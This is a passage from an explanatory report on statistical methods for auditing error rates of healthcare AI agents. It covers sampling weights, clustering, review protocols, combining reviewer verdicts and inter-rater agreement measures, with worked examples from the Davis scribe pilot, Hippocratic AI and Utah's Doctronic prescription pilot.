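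The safest approach is to keep sampled calls that were not reviewed in the log and show how much they could change the error rate. If auditors draw 1,000 calls, review 950 and find 4 harmful errors, the rate among reviewed calls is 0.42%. The rate in the full sample is 0.4% if none of the other 50 calls contained a harmful error, and 5.4% if all of them did. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the term "identification bounds" for limits of this kind. They reflect uncertainty about the unreviewed calls, whereas a confidence interval reflects chance in which calls were drawn. A larger sample will not narrow the bounds if the same share of calls goes unreviewed.

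CMS uses the pessimistic limit, treating a payment as improper if the provider does not supply the records. This rule is probably too harsh to produce a realistic estimate in a call audit, but it is a useful check when the vendor holds the recordings, because the vendor gains nothing by failing to supply one.

### Weighting the results

If some calls were more likely to be selected than others, the raw error rate is misleading. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 medication calls and 90,000 routine calls, and auditors review 500 of each.

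| Stratum | Calls in frame | Calls reviewed | Errors found | Rate | Sampling weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 20 | 100 |
| Routine | 90,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% raw | | 280, or 0.28% |

The raw rate of 0.6% is more than twice the weighted rate of 0.28% because medication calls make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the frame. The sampling weights correct for this by counting each reviewed medication call as 20 calls in the frame and each reviewed routine call as 180. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses an equivalent method, multiplying each group's average by its share of the whole pool. Here, 10% of 1.0% plus 90% of 0.2% also gives 0.28%.

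The general version is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. It works for any design in which the auditors know each call's chance of selection:

R̂ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, adding over the reviewed calls

N is the number of calls in the frame, and yᵢ is 1 if call i contains the error and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that call i enters the sample is πᵢ, so its sampling weight is 1/πᵢ. To estimate the error rate, the auditors add up the weights of the sampled calls with errors and divide by N. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) notes that such estimates are unbiased whenever every πᵢ is above zero. No weight can make up for a type of call that could never be selected. A programme that reviews a different share of cases in each phase, such as Utah's phased review of AI prescription renewals, needs separate weights for each phase.

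The variance measures the estimate's random error. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses the standard formula, which depends on the chance πᵢⱼ that calls i and j both enter the sample:

Var(R̂) = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ) × (yⱼ/πⱼ), adding over all pairs of calls in the frame

When i and j are the same call, πᵢⱼ is simply πᵢ, and a call with an error contributes (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ to the sum. That contribution is 19 for a medication call with a 1 in 20 chance of selection and 179 for a routine call with a 1 in 180 chance. In this example, pairs of different calls barely change the sum, because selecting one call has almost no effect on another's chance of being selected.

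Auditors don't know how many errors the frame contains, so they use their estimates of 100 and 180. The sum is 100 × 19 plus 180 × 179, or 34,120. Its square root is about 185 errors, which is 0.18% of the 100,000 calls. This standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is large compared with the estimate of 0.28%. Nearly all of it comes from the routine calls. Finding no errors in the routine sample would have made the estimate 0.10%, and finding two would have made it 0.46%.

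Stratifying did not make the overall rate more precise in this case. If the true rates are 1.0% and 0.2%, a simple random sample of 1,000 calls would have estimated the overall rate with a standard error of about 0.17%. Stratifying did improve the estimate for medication calls, reducing its standard error from about 1.0% to about 0.4%. The best split depends on which rate the hospital needs. For the most precise overall rate, the auditors would have needed to review about 200 medication calls and 800 routine ones.

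### Calls that share a patient, site or script

Auditors usually learn less from several calls with the same patient than from the same number of calls with different patients. If the agent struggles with a patient's accent in one call, it will probably struggle in that patient's other calls. Calls from one hospital may all contain the same wrong callback number, and a badly written question can cause the same omission in every call that uses that script. Statisticians call such groups of related calls clusters.

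The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance. If auditors choose patients at random and review m calls from each, it is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are within a cluster. It is 0 if two calls from the same patient are no more alike than calls from different patients, and 1 if all of a patient's calls have the same result. With five calls per patient and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8, so the auditors' 1,800 calls give as much information as 1,000 independent calls. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much as 360 independent calls, one for each patient.

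The Horvitz–Thompson variance accounts for the same problem. When auditors review all of a selected patient's calls, those calls always enter the sample together, so πᵢⱼ is much larger than πᵢπⱼ. Every pair of errors from the same patient then adds to the variance.

Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. If the 1,800 calls come from three randomly chosen hospitals, 600 from each, a ρ of just 0.01 gives a design effect of about 7, so the calls provide only as much information as about 260 independent calls. Sites can differ widely when people handle the calls. In the English triage study, the odds of potential under-triage were more than seven times as high at one service as at another on one measure, and more than five times as high on the other. The odds also varied widely between individual clinicians. An AI agent may remove much of the variation between clinicians, but a fault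 in its software or script can affect thousands of calls.

If auditors draw individual calls at random from the full list of a month's calls, the ordinary formula works for that month without a correction for clustering, even if some patients called several times. CMS points out that random selections remain independent even when the items are similar. Clustering matters if auditors select whole patients or sites, or if they want to apply the result to new hospitals or later months. A new fault in the script could affect every call in those hospitals or months, and the original sample would not reveal it.

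### The 356-note scribe pilot

A pilot at the University of California, Davis shows how the choice of records can limit what an error rate means. An AI system listened to clinic visits and drafted notes for physicians to correct. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 31 physicians used it to produce 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians evaluated 356 of the drafts (4.7%) and found that 19 of those (5.3%) contained errors that posed a serious or imminent risk of harm if left uncorrected.

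The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and evaluated drafts from their own visits. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to assess ten notes on each of two days during a three-week period, but they don't describe any random selection. Most physicians assessed fewer than 20 notes, and the 356 evaluations were 57% of the 620 requested.

The number of notes per physician ranged from 10 to 809, but the median number evaluated was 11. If the physician with 809 notes evaluated 11, each represented about 74 notes, whereas a physician with 10 notes could have evaluated them all. The raw rate of 5.3% counts every evaluated note equally. Weighting each physician's results by the number of notes produced would correct for this difference, but not for how physicians chose which notes to evaluate. They may have been more likely to fill in the form after noticing a bad error, or they may have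 skipped long, complicated notes on busy days, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The pilot's only endocrinologist evaluated no notes, so the sample provides no information about that physician's drafts.

If the 356 notes had been a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.4% to 8.2%. That interval is probably too narrow even before considering bias, because each physician's notes form a cluster judged by one person. With about 12 notes per physician and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the 356 notes would provide about as much information as 230 independent notes. The sample also does not justify multiplying 5.3% by 7,545 to estimate that roughly 400 drafts had serious errors.

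An earlier abstract by Taylor and colleagues reported that 2.5% of notes had serious errors. The published figure for serious hallucinations alone is also 2.5%, so the abstract may have left out the other types of error.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of AI-written notes, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial products. That is close to the 32% of notes with a quality concern in the Davis pilot, but the pilot counted concerns of any severity, whereas the newer study first filtered out the less important candidate errors. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right. The newer study also used recorded consultations and invented scenarios, and two AI models, not the treating physicians, judged the possible errors.

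## Reviewing the calls and settling disagreements

In the Davis pilot, physicians judged drafts from their own visits and could often remember what the patient had said. People who audit phone calls were not on the line, so they depend on what the system stored. They also have to settle disagreements, and the rule they use can change the estimated error rate severalfold, even when every reviewer's verdict stays the same.

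### Choosing and training the reviewers

A nurse who does follow-up calls after joint surgery can judge most such calls, and will know that a tight calf can be a warning sign. Physicians cost more, so auditors often keep them for calls that nurses find difficult. The reviewers' employer also matters, because a vendor's own clinicians have a stake in finding the product safe, although they know it and are easy to recruit. Outside clinicians remove that bias, but somebody has to pay them and explain what the agent is supposed to do.

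Reviewers then need practice. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, Berge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-suggested questions helped Norwegian nurses handle simulated emergency calls. Two of the researchers separately rated the same 20 recordings, then compared and discussed their scores. This takes a few hours and makes reviewers less likely to each apply their own standard. In an audit, the practice calls should come from outside the sample, because reviewers who have discussed a call can no longer judge it independently.

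One of the two researchers rated all the remaining calls and took doubtful ones to a small group. This saves a lot of work and is defensible in a before-and-after comparison, where a rater's strictness affects both halves and cancels out. An audit estimates a single error rate, so a strict reviewer makes that rate higher.

### The review form

A structured form makes every reviewer check the same things. Fotland and colleagues used a Danish form with 24 items on medical content, communication and overall quality. The lowest grade for most items is "incorrectly omitted". Reviewers mark an item "not applicable" if the nurse was right to leave it out. Triage has its own scale, from severe under-triage to severe over-triage, with the best grade in the middle.

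Scoring each item separately can reveal a problem that an overall score hides. When the nurses used the AI suggestions, their overall communication score fell only from 7.06 to 6.97 out of 10, but they did worse at asking where the patient was and at making sure the caller could understand and follow their decision.

For a phone agent, the form should cover the five kinds of error and the harm grade, with a space for the time of each error in the recording so that someone else can find it. Omissions are easier to count if the form lists the questions the agent should have asked, so that a reviewer can tick off each one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes such a list for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI should ask about unusual bruising and other bleeding, signs of bleeding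 in the brain, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. It should send the patient to a physician if any answer is "yes".

A long form slows the review, and reviewers may stop looking for problems it doesn't list. Including a box for unexpected problems helps reviewers keep looking for them.

### Audio or transcript

Another invented patient, Mrs Lind, is at home after a hip replacement and has been prescribed the blood thinner apixaban. When the agent asks about her medicines, she says, "I haven't been taking the blood thinner." The speech-recognition software transcribes this as "I have been taking the blood thinner." The agent says that's good and tells her to carry on as she is.

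On the recording, a patient at risk of a clot says she has stopped taking the medicine that prevents clots, and the agent tells her to carry on. In the transcript, the agent appears to handle the same call very well.

As with Mr Harris's "cuff", the agent's reply fits the transcript, so a reviewer who reads only the transcript will probably pass the call. Asking reviewers to play the recording only if the transcript looks odd won't help much, because this one looks normal. Some vendors may produce a cleaner transcript after the call that would show the mismatch, so auditors should find out which version they have.

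Listening to a call takes longer than reading its transcript, but reviewers who listen can hear breathlessness, slurred speech and confusion, which a transcript usually leaves out. If the average call lasts six minutes and a reviewer can read a transcript in two, 1,000 calls take 100 hours to hear and about 33 to read. Auditors who can't listen to every call could read every transcript and listen to a random 200 calls, to see how often hearing the recording changes the verdict.

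### The patient's record

Reviewers can't detect some errors even from a perfect recording, because they don't know enough about the patient. The Utah memo compares dispensing records, which list the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, with full health records, which may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge summaries. A recent kidney test, for example, can show that a patient's usual dose of the diabetes drug metformin is no longer safe.

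A reviewer who has only the information the AI had can judge whether its decision was reasonable, but needs a fuller record to judge whether it was right for the patient. These two judgments produce different error rates, so an audit should state which one its reviewers made.

Access to patient records requires permission and adds time to every review. The records also show how the patient did later, which can influence the reviewers' judgment, so someone else should first remove everything dated after the call.

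### Blinding and double reading

Fotland and colleagues renamed their files so that raters could not tell which nurse had taken a call, which centre it came from, or whether it took place before or after the change. Auditors can hide the agent's software version in the same way, since a reviewer who knows that a call came from the new version may expect fewer errors. This requires little more than time to prepare the files, but reviewers may still recognise the new version if it has a different voice.

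Reviewers also shouldn't know why a call is in the sample. If they know it was chosen because of a complaint or an automated rating, they will probably search it harder for errors than they search other calls. Mixing suspicious calls with ordinary ones in the same batch helps hide why each was chosen.

The most expensive safeguard is independent double reading, in which two people review each call and neither sees the other's verdict until both have finished. If the second reviewer can see that a respected colleague marked "no error", the second reading may add little. Double reading doubles the work, but it catches errors that one person misses and shows how often reviewers disagree, which auditors need to know to calculate kappa. If auditors can't afford to double-read every call, they can double-read a random subset.

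### Turning two verdicts into one

Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls contain a harmful error. Each reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of error-free calls, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. The true rate is 1%, but the reported rate depends on how the auditors combine the reviewers' verdicts.

| Rule for counting an error | True errors counted | False alarms counted | Reported rate |
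|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80 | 99 | 1.79% |
| Either of two reviewers found an error | 96 | 197 | 2.93% |
| Both reviewers found an error | 64 | 1 | 0.65% |
| Majority of three equally good reviewers | 90 | 3 | 0.93% |
| Two reviewers, with a senior tie-breaker who is always right | 96 | 1 | 0.97% |

The "either" rule misses the fewest errors, but it nearly triples the estimated error rate because it keeps every false alarm from both reviewers. When errors are rare, most calls are error-free, so even careful reviewers raise many false alarms. The rule is better for choosing calls for a closer look than for deciding whether they contain errors. Requiring both reviewers to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but also more than a third of the true errors. The NOHARM rule that all three physicians must agree on a severe grade lowers the count of severe errors for the same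 reason.

A majority vote among three reviewers requires a third reviewer only for the 228 calls on which the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. This gives exactly the same result as having all three review every call, provided the third reviewer doesn't see the earlier verdicts and judges the disputed calls as he or she would have when reviewing all of them.

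A senior tie-breaker also reads only those 228 calls. The senior's experience may improve the verdicts, but relying on a single tie-breaker makes the error rate depend heavily on one person. Even a tie-breaker who is always right can't recover the four errors that both reviewers missed or remove the one false alarm they shared. If both reviewers work from transcripts, they will share many more than these five mistakes.

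The result of consensus discussion is harder to predict. Two reviewers who talk through their 228 disagreements could end up with an error rate anywhere between 0.65% and 2.93%, depending on who gives way. Discussion is useful when one reviewer overlooked something, such as a remark near the end of the call, but a junior nurse may give way to a senior one who is wrong. Auditors should keep the original verdicts so that they can see whether discussion usually moves the verdict towards "no error".

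### Three tiers of review at Hippocratic AI

Hippocratic AI, by contrast, sent only some of its test calls to a second reviewer. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* reports that the company had 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians, all licensed in the United States, evaluate more than 307,000 calls across four versions of its agent.

In the first tier, clinicians flagged possible errors, from minor inaccuracies to significant safety concerns. These were apparently the same clinicians who made the calls and played the patients. Hippocratic AI's own nurses then assessed every flagged call, and physicians adjudicated when necessary. The company's published error rates for these versions of the agent come from this procedure.

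The tiers save experts a great deal of time. If the 265 physicians had divided all the calls among themselves, each would have had more than 1,100 to review. Clinicians who play the patient know what they said, so they can notice when the agent misheard it more easily than someone reading a transcript can. But they have to act the part while judging the replies, and may not notice when the agent fails to ask a question it should have asked.

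If only flagged calls move up a tier, later reviewers can remove errors from the count but can't add errors the first tier missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test calls contain a harmful error. The callers flag 70 of these, along with 200 error-free calls by mistake. The nurses and physicians dismiss all 200 false alarms but also wrongly dismiss seven real errors. They report 63 errors, or 0.63%, when the true rate is 1%. Better physicians might have kept those seven, but they never saw the 30 that the callers missed.

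The remedy is to send some unflagged calls to the next tier as well. In this example, a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,730 unflagged calls would contain about three of the missed errors. Each sampled call represents nearly ten unflagged calls, so the auditors would estimate about 30 missed errors. The estimate would be rough because the sample contains so few errors, but without the sample the auditors would have no evidence about what the first tier missed.

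### Utah's prescription pilot

The clearest published review protocol set with a regulator covers an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions in Utah. The system handles written requests in a web app, not phone calls. A patient asks to renew one of about 190 medicines, submits a photo of the label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The AI then either proposes a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

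The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review in Schedule B, part 3C. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a newer pilot with similar stages for first prescriptions of acne treatments from Nolla Health.

| Phase | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne treatments) |
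|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients: physicians review every decision before the pharmacy receives it | First 100 patients: a physician approves every prescription before issue |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients: physicians review every decision afterwards | 500 patients: a physician reviews prescriptions daily, after issue |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample each week |

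In the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot, physicians assess whether each decision was appropriate and the medication history accurate, and how well the AI checked for drug interactions, assessed symptoms and reasoned about them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the pilot must show consistent safety in the first phase before the second can begin. Part 3C makes the rate of agreement between physicians and the AI a benchmark but sets no minimum rate.

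Press accounts describe the phases differently. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 prescriptions, rather than those of the first 250 patients. This changes the denominator because, according to one of Doctronic's founders, many patients come back for a second or third medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. If physicians saw only 10% of cases in that phase, most decisions about its 1,000 patients would go unreviewed.

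In the first five months, all within phase 1, the AI proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Across all cases, the AI and the first physician therefore agreed about 85% of the time. The other 15% were not necessarily harmful errors, since a needless escalation mostly wastes time and a request for a blood test doesn't mean the renewal was wrong.

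A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare reports that the share of renewals approved rose from 91% to 97% once approval by either physician was enough, which means the second physician approved six of every nine that the first had not. The renewals that the first physician had approved did not get a second reading, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement with the AI but not lower it.

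Suppose instead that the second physician had read all 100 renewals without seeing the first physician's verdicts, and was equally strict. The second would also have approved 91, made up of six that the first had doubted and 85 that the first had approved. So 85 renewals would have had two approvals, 12 would have had one, and three would have had none. The published figure could then have been 85% if it required approval by both physicians, 91% if it relied on one chosen in advance, or 97% if approval by either was enough.

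On these assumptions, the two physicians would agree with each other on 88 of the 100 renewals, close to their 91% agreement with the AI. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, which states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Ordinary differences between physicians probably explain some of the nine doubts and some of the 91 approvals.

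The same thing can happen in a call audit when a hospital asks a senior physician to recheck only the errors that nurses found. The hospital is then using the "both reviewers" rule, perhaps without realising it. In the earlier example, the audit would produce an error rate of 0.65% instead of the true 1%.

Doctronic's own physicians carried out these reviews, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. When the AI and the physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk on a published scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are mildly reassuring, but they don't cover cases where the AI and the physician made the same mistake.

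### What reviewers cannot hear

Reviewers can't tell from a recording what happened after the call, such as whether the patient went into hospital that night, or misunderstood a correct instruction and took two tablets instead of one. They may also miss harm that builds up over many contacts. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, warned that patients who keep refilling medicines without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal could look reasonable to somebody reviewing one request at a time.

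Doctronic may also not learn when a renewal harms a patient. It must report any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. But a patient who bled after a renewal and went to an emergency department might never have told Doctronic.

Auditors can look for such patients by linking calls to hospital and pharmacy records, as Higham and colleagues did with hospital records for Dora. The auditors choose the outcomes and time window in advance, for example any emergency visit or admission within seven days, then match patients by a hospital or insurance number. Some patients would have gone into hospital whatever the agent told them, so the auditors also need a comparison group, such as similar patients called by nurses. Pharmacy records can show that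 Mrs Lind collected her apixaban, but not that she stopped taking it.

When auditors learn that a patient was admitted after a call, they will want to replay it. Like Doctronic's review, this one can be one-sided, but in the opposite direction. If reviewers found no error the first time, a second review can only add one, and reviewers who know about the admission are more likely to find one. It is better to mix these calls with calls to similar patients who stayed well and to hide the outcomes from reviewers. Any extra errors should stay separate from the error rate in the random sample, because calls followed by a bad outcome were more likely to be reviewed again.

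A nurse can also ring a random sample of patients a day or two after the agent's call and ask what they understood and which medicines they have taken. Mrs Lind would probably say she had stopped the apixaban, and the nurse could intervene in time, whereas an audit two months later would be too late. Call-backs take staff time, and some patients will misremember or won't pick up. Those who don't answer may be in hospital, so auditors should check their records before assuming they are well.

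## Reviewer agreement and how reviewer mistakes distort the rate

When two people review the same calls separately, auditors can check how often their verdicts match. They usually report this agreement as a single number, but there are several ways to calculate it, and the same pair of reviewers can score excellently on one measure and only moderately on another.

Suppose two nurses each review the same 1,000 calls for harmful errors:

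| | Second nurse flags | Second nurse doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First nurse doesn't flag | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Each nurse flags 10 calls, but only five of these are the same calls.

### Five measures from one table

Raw agreement, the share of calls on which both reviewers give the same verdict, is 990 of 1,000 here, or 99%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from calls in which neither nurse heard anything wrong. If each nurse had flagged ten calls at random without listening, they would still have agreed about 98% of the time.

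Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each nurse flags 1% of calls, so by chance both would flag 0.01 × 0.01 of them and both would pass 0.99 × 0.99, for a total chance agreement of 0.9802. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

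Cohen's kappa needs the same two reviewers on every call because it uses each reviewer's own flagging rate. Fleiss' kappa uses one pooled rate for all reviewers, so it also works when different pairs from a larger team review different calls, as in most large audits. In this example, the two kappas are equal because both nurses flag 1% of calls.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that reviewers agree by chance only when they are guessing, and that they don't guess on easy calls. AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of all verdicts that are flags. With q at 1%, chance agreement is only 0.0198, and AC1 is 0.99.

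The prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, which is 0.98 here. It therefore adds no information to raw agreement.

Positive agreement leaves out the calls that both nurses passed. It is twice the number of calls that both flagged, divided by the total number of flags. Here that is 10/20, or 50%. If one of these nurses flags a call, there is a 50% chance that the other flagged it too.

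### The kappa paradox

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to tables like this one, where reviewers agree on almost everything but kappa is low. This happens because kappa depends on how common the flags are, as well as on how often reviewers disagree. In each of the following three audits of 1,000 calls, the nurses disagree on ten calls, five flagged only by the first nurse and five only by the second.

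| Measure | Both flag 5 calls | Both flag 0 calls | Both flag 495 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| PABAK | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 0% | 99% |

Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that kappa can rise when one reviewer flags many more calls than the other, even if raw agreement stays the same. This effect hardly matters when errors are rare. If one nurse had made all ten of the unshared flags in the original example, kappa would have risen only from 0.495 to 0.496. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* discusses their work on two-by-two tables.

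Statisticians still disagree about which measure to report. Critics of kappa object that it can be low even for careful reviewers simply because errors are rare, and that kappas from audits with different error rates can't be compared. Gwet presented AC1 as a more stable alternative in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* provides some experimental support for AC1. It compared seven measures with raters' observed reliability, which averaged 0.555 in one analysis. The kappa estimate was only about 0.24, while raw agreement was too high by 0.13. AC1 had the smallest average error, at 0.09, followed closely by a measure that is identical to PABAK when there are only two possible verdicts.

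The middle column of the table supports the case for kappa. The nurses there do not agree on a single error, yet AC1 is 0.99. A hospital that published only AC1 would suggest that its reviewers can reliably recognise a harmful error, when there is no evidence that they can. Reporting kappa, which is about zero, would rightly alert readers to that lack of evidence.

For rare errors, positive agreement seems the most useful measure, because the error rate comes entirely from the flagged calls. It also helps explain the paradox. Fleiss' kappa equals (positive agreement − q) / (1 − q), so it nearly matches positive agreement when q is close to zero. For the nurses, positive agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.49. The low kappa therefore reflects a real problem, because each nurse confirms only half of the other's flags.

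Positive agreement doesn't correct for agreement by chance, which is harmless when reviewers flag 1% of calls but misleading when they flag half. It is also calculated from very few calls. The nurses flagged only 15 different calls between them, so the 95% confidence interval for their 50% positive agreement runs from roughly 21% to 76%. The best solution is for auditors to publish all four counts from the table, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

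### How well clinicians agree in practice

Clinicians often disagree about errors even when errors are common. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested software that warns clinicians about possible mistakes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. A panel of 108 physicians read visit records and scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. For 1,387 of the 5,666 visits, two physicians scored the record independently.

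| Part of the visit | Scores within one point | Fleiss' kappa for "error or no error" |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 78% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 66% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 69% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 67% | 0.22 |

The percentages look better than the kappas partly because they count scores within one point of each other as agreement. A 2 and a 3 therefore agree under this definition, even though only the 2 counts as an error.

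The rarity of errors can't explain these low kappas, because the published results imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the software and 49% with it. With errors that common, a kappa of 0.22 means that two physicians agreed on whether there was a treatment error in about 61% of visits, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Positive agreement would have been about 63%, higher than the nurses' 50%, even though the nurses' kappa was more than twice as high. It therefore makes little sense to compare kappas from audits with very different error rates.

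Korom and colleagues had tried to prevent such disagreement by giving the panel agreed examples of every score, training by video call and regular sessions for questions. The disagreement damages their main result less than it would damage an audit's error rate, because they were comparing two groups of visits and the physicians didn't know which group a record came from.

Better agreement is possible. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six mental health clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa, was 0.77. They used a form with 30 defined items, practised beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Many of the items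 also covered things a rater could simply check, such as whether the chatbot asked if the user was suicidal or unsafe. Failure to ask this accounted for 144 of the 322 ratings of "high potential for harm".

Even so, the three clinicians all agreed on only 75% of ratings. The most common disagreement between two of them was also the most extreme, with one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Nearly a quarter of all ratings were in the harmful category, so these figures don't show how well the same clinicians would agree about an error that occurs once in a thousand calls.

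Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked to judge. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the records of patients who had died. Agreement was good on whether medical care had harmed the patient, but only fair on whether anyone could have prevented it. Reviewers of phone calls may likewise agree that the agent misheard a word but disagree about whether the mistake was dangerous. The committee also found more harm when it reviewed the same records again, so some of the disagreement between two reviewers probably arises because each reviewer's own judgments vary from day to day.

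The same study shows that a kappa calculated from a handful of cases means little. Reviewers compared their opinions on what had caused the harm in nine deaths. They agreed on 78% of the deaths, and kappa was 0.5, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.

### A study that dropped kappa

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether rubrics, or fixed lists of scoring criteria, detect errors in medical answers written by AI. The researchers planted one error in each answer. To check whether the errors mattered, they asked twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, whether each change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers compared the original and altered answers in each of 117 pairs. Reviewers said yes 80% of the time, and they agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs, or 69%. The researchers decided that kappa was too unstable to report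 as their main measure.

Cohen's kappa was unsuitable because the pairs of reviewers kept changing, so the choice of which reviewer was "first" was arbitrary. When Farrow and colleagues shuffled those labels 200 times, kappa changed sign for several types of error. They then tried Fleiss' kappa on 81 pairs involving a plain error, such as a false dose. Reviewers agreed on 84% of these, but kappa was only 0.29, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.57. They attributed the low kappa to the large majority of "yes" answers and reported raw agreement instead.

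Kappa was imprecise, as reported, but raw agreement obscures how little the reviewers agreed beyond chance. If reviewers say yes 80% of the time, they will agree on about 68% of pairs by chance, and the observed figure was 69%. The published counts also imply that both reviewers said no for only five pairs, while in another 36 pairs one said no and the other yes. Agreement on "no", the rarer answer, was therefore about 22%, close to what chance would produce. Most of the disagreement concerned subtler changes, such as an invented citation for a true claim, whereas all 18 verdicts on dosage errors were "yes".

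### Why agreement is not accuracy

Even a precise measure of agreement doesn't show whether reviewers are right. The nurses' table, for example, fits two situations. In one, the 1,000 calls contain five harmful errors, and both nurses catch all five but each also raises five false alarms. In the other, the calls contain 20 harmful errors, and each nurse catches only half and raises no false alarms. Five errors would then be among the 985 calls that neither nurse flagged. The true rate could therefore be 0.5% or 2.0%, and all five measures of agreement would be the same.

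Reviewers can also agree perfectly because they miss the same errors. Suppose 1,000 calls contain 20 harmful errors, and ten of them can be heard on the recording but don't show in the transcript, like the "calf" that became "cuff" in Mr Harris's call. Two excellent nurses who read only the transcripts would both find the other ten and nothing else. Their kappa would be 1, but the error rate they estimated would be half the true one. Adding more nurses would not help if they all worked from the same transcripts.

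A review form can also cause reviewers to miss errors. When Farrow and colleagues used the same rubric to score answers with and without a planted error, the most common result was a tie. This was also true for each of the three AI models they tried as graders on a subset of the answers. Although the clinicians had agreed that wrong doses mattered, these were among the errors that the rubrics detected least well. The rubrics usually didn't mention the specific fact that the error had changed, so even a more careful grader had nothing to check it against. A call review form that asks whether the agent "gave appropriate medication advice" may have the same weakness.

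### How a few false alarms can swamp the rate

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of true errors they flag, and their specificity is the share of error-free calls they leave unflagged. When errors are rare, specificity affects the estimated error rate much more than sensitivity does.

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 0.1% of calls, and reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. Of 100,000 reviewed calls, 100 contain an error, and the reviewers flag 80 of those. They also wrongly flag 0.5% of the other 99,900, which is about 500 calls. The audit therefore reports about 580 errors, a rate of 0.58% when the true rate is 0.1%, and about 86% of the flagged calls contain no harmful error.

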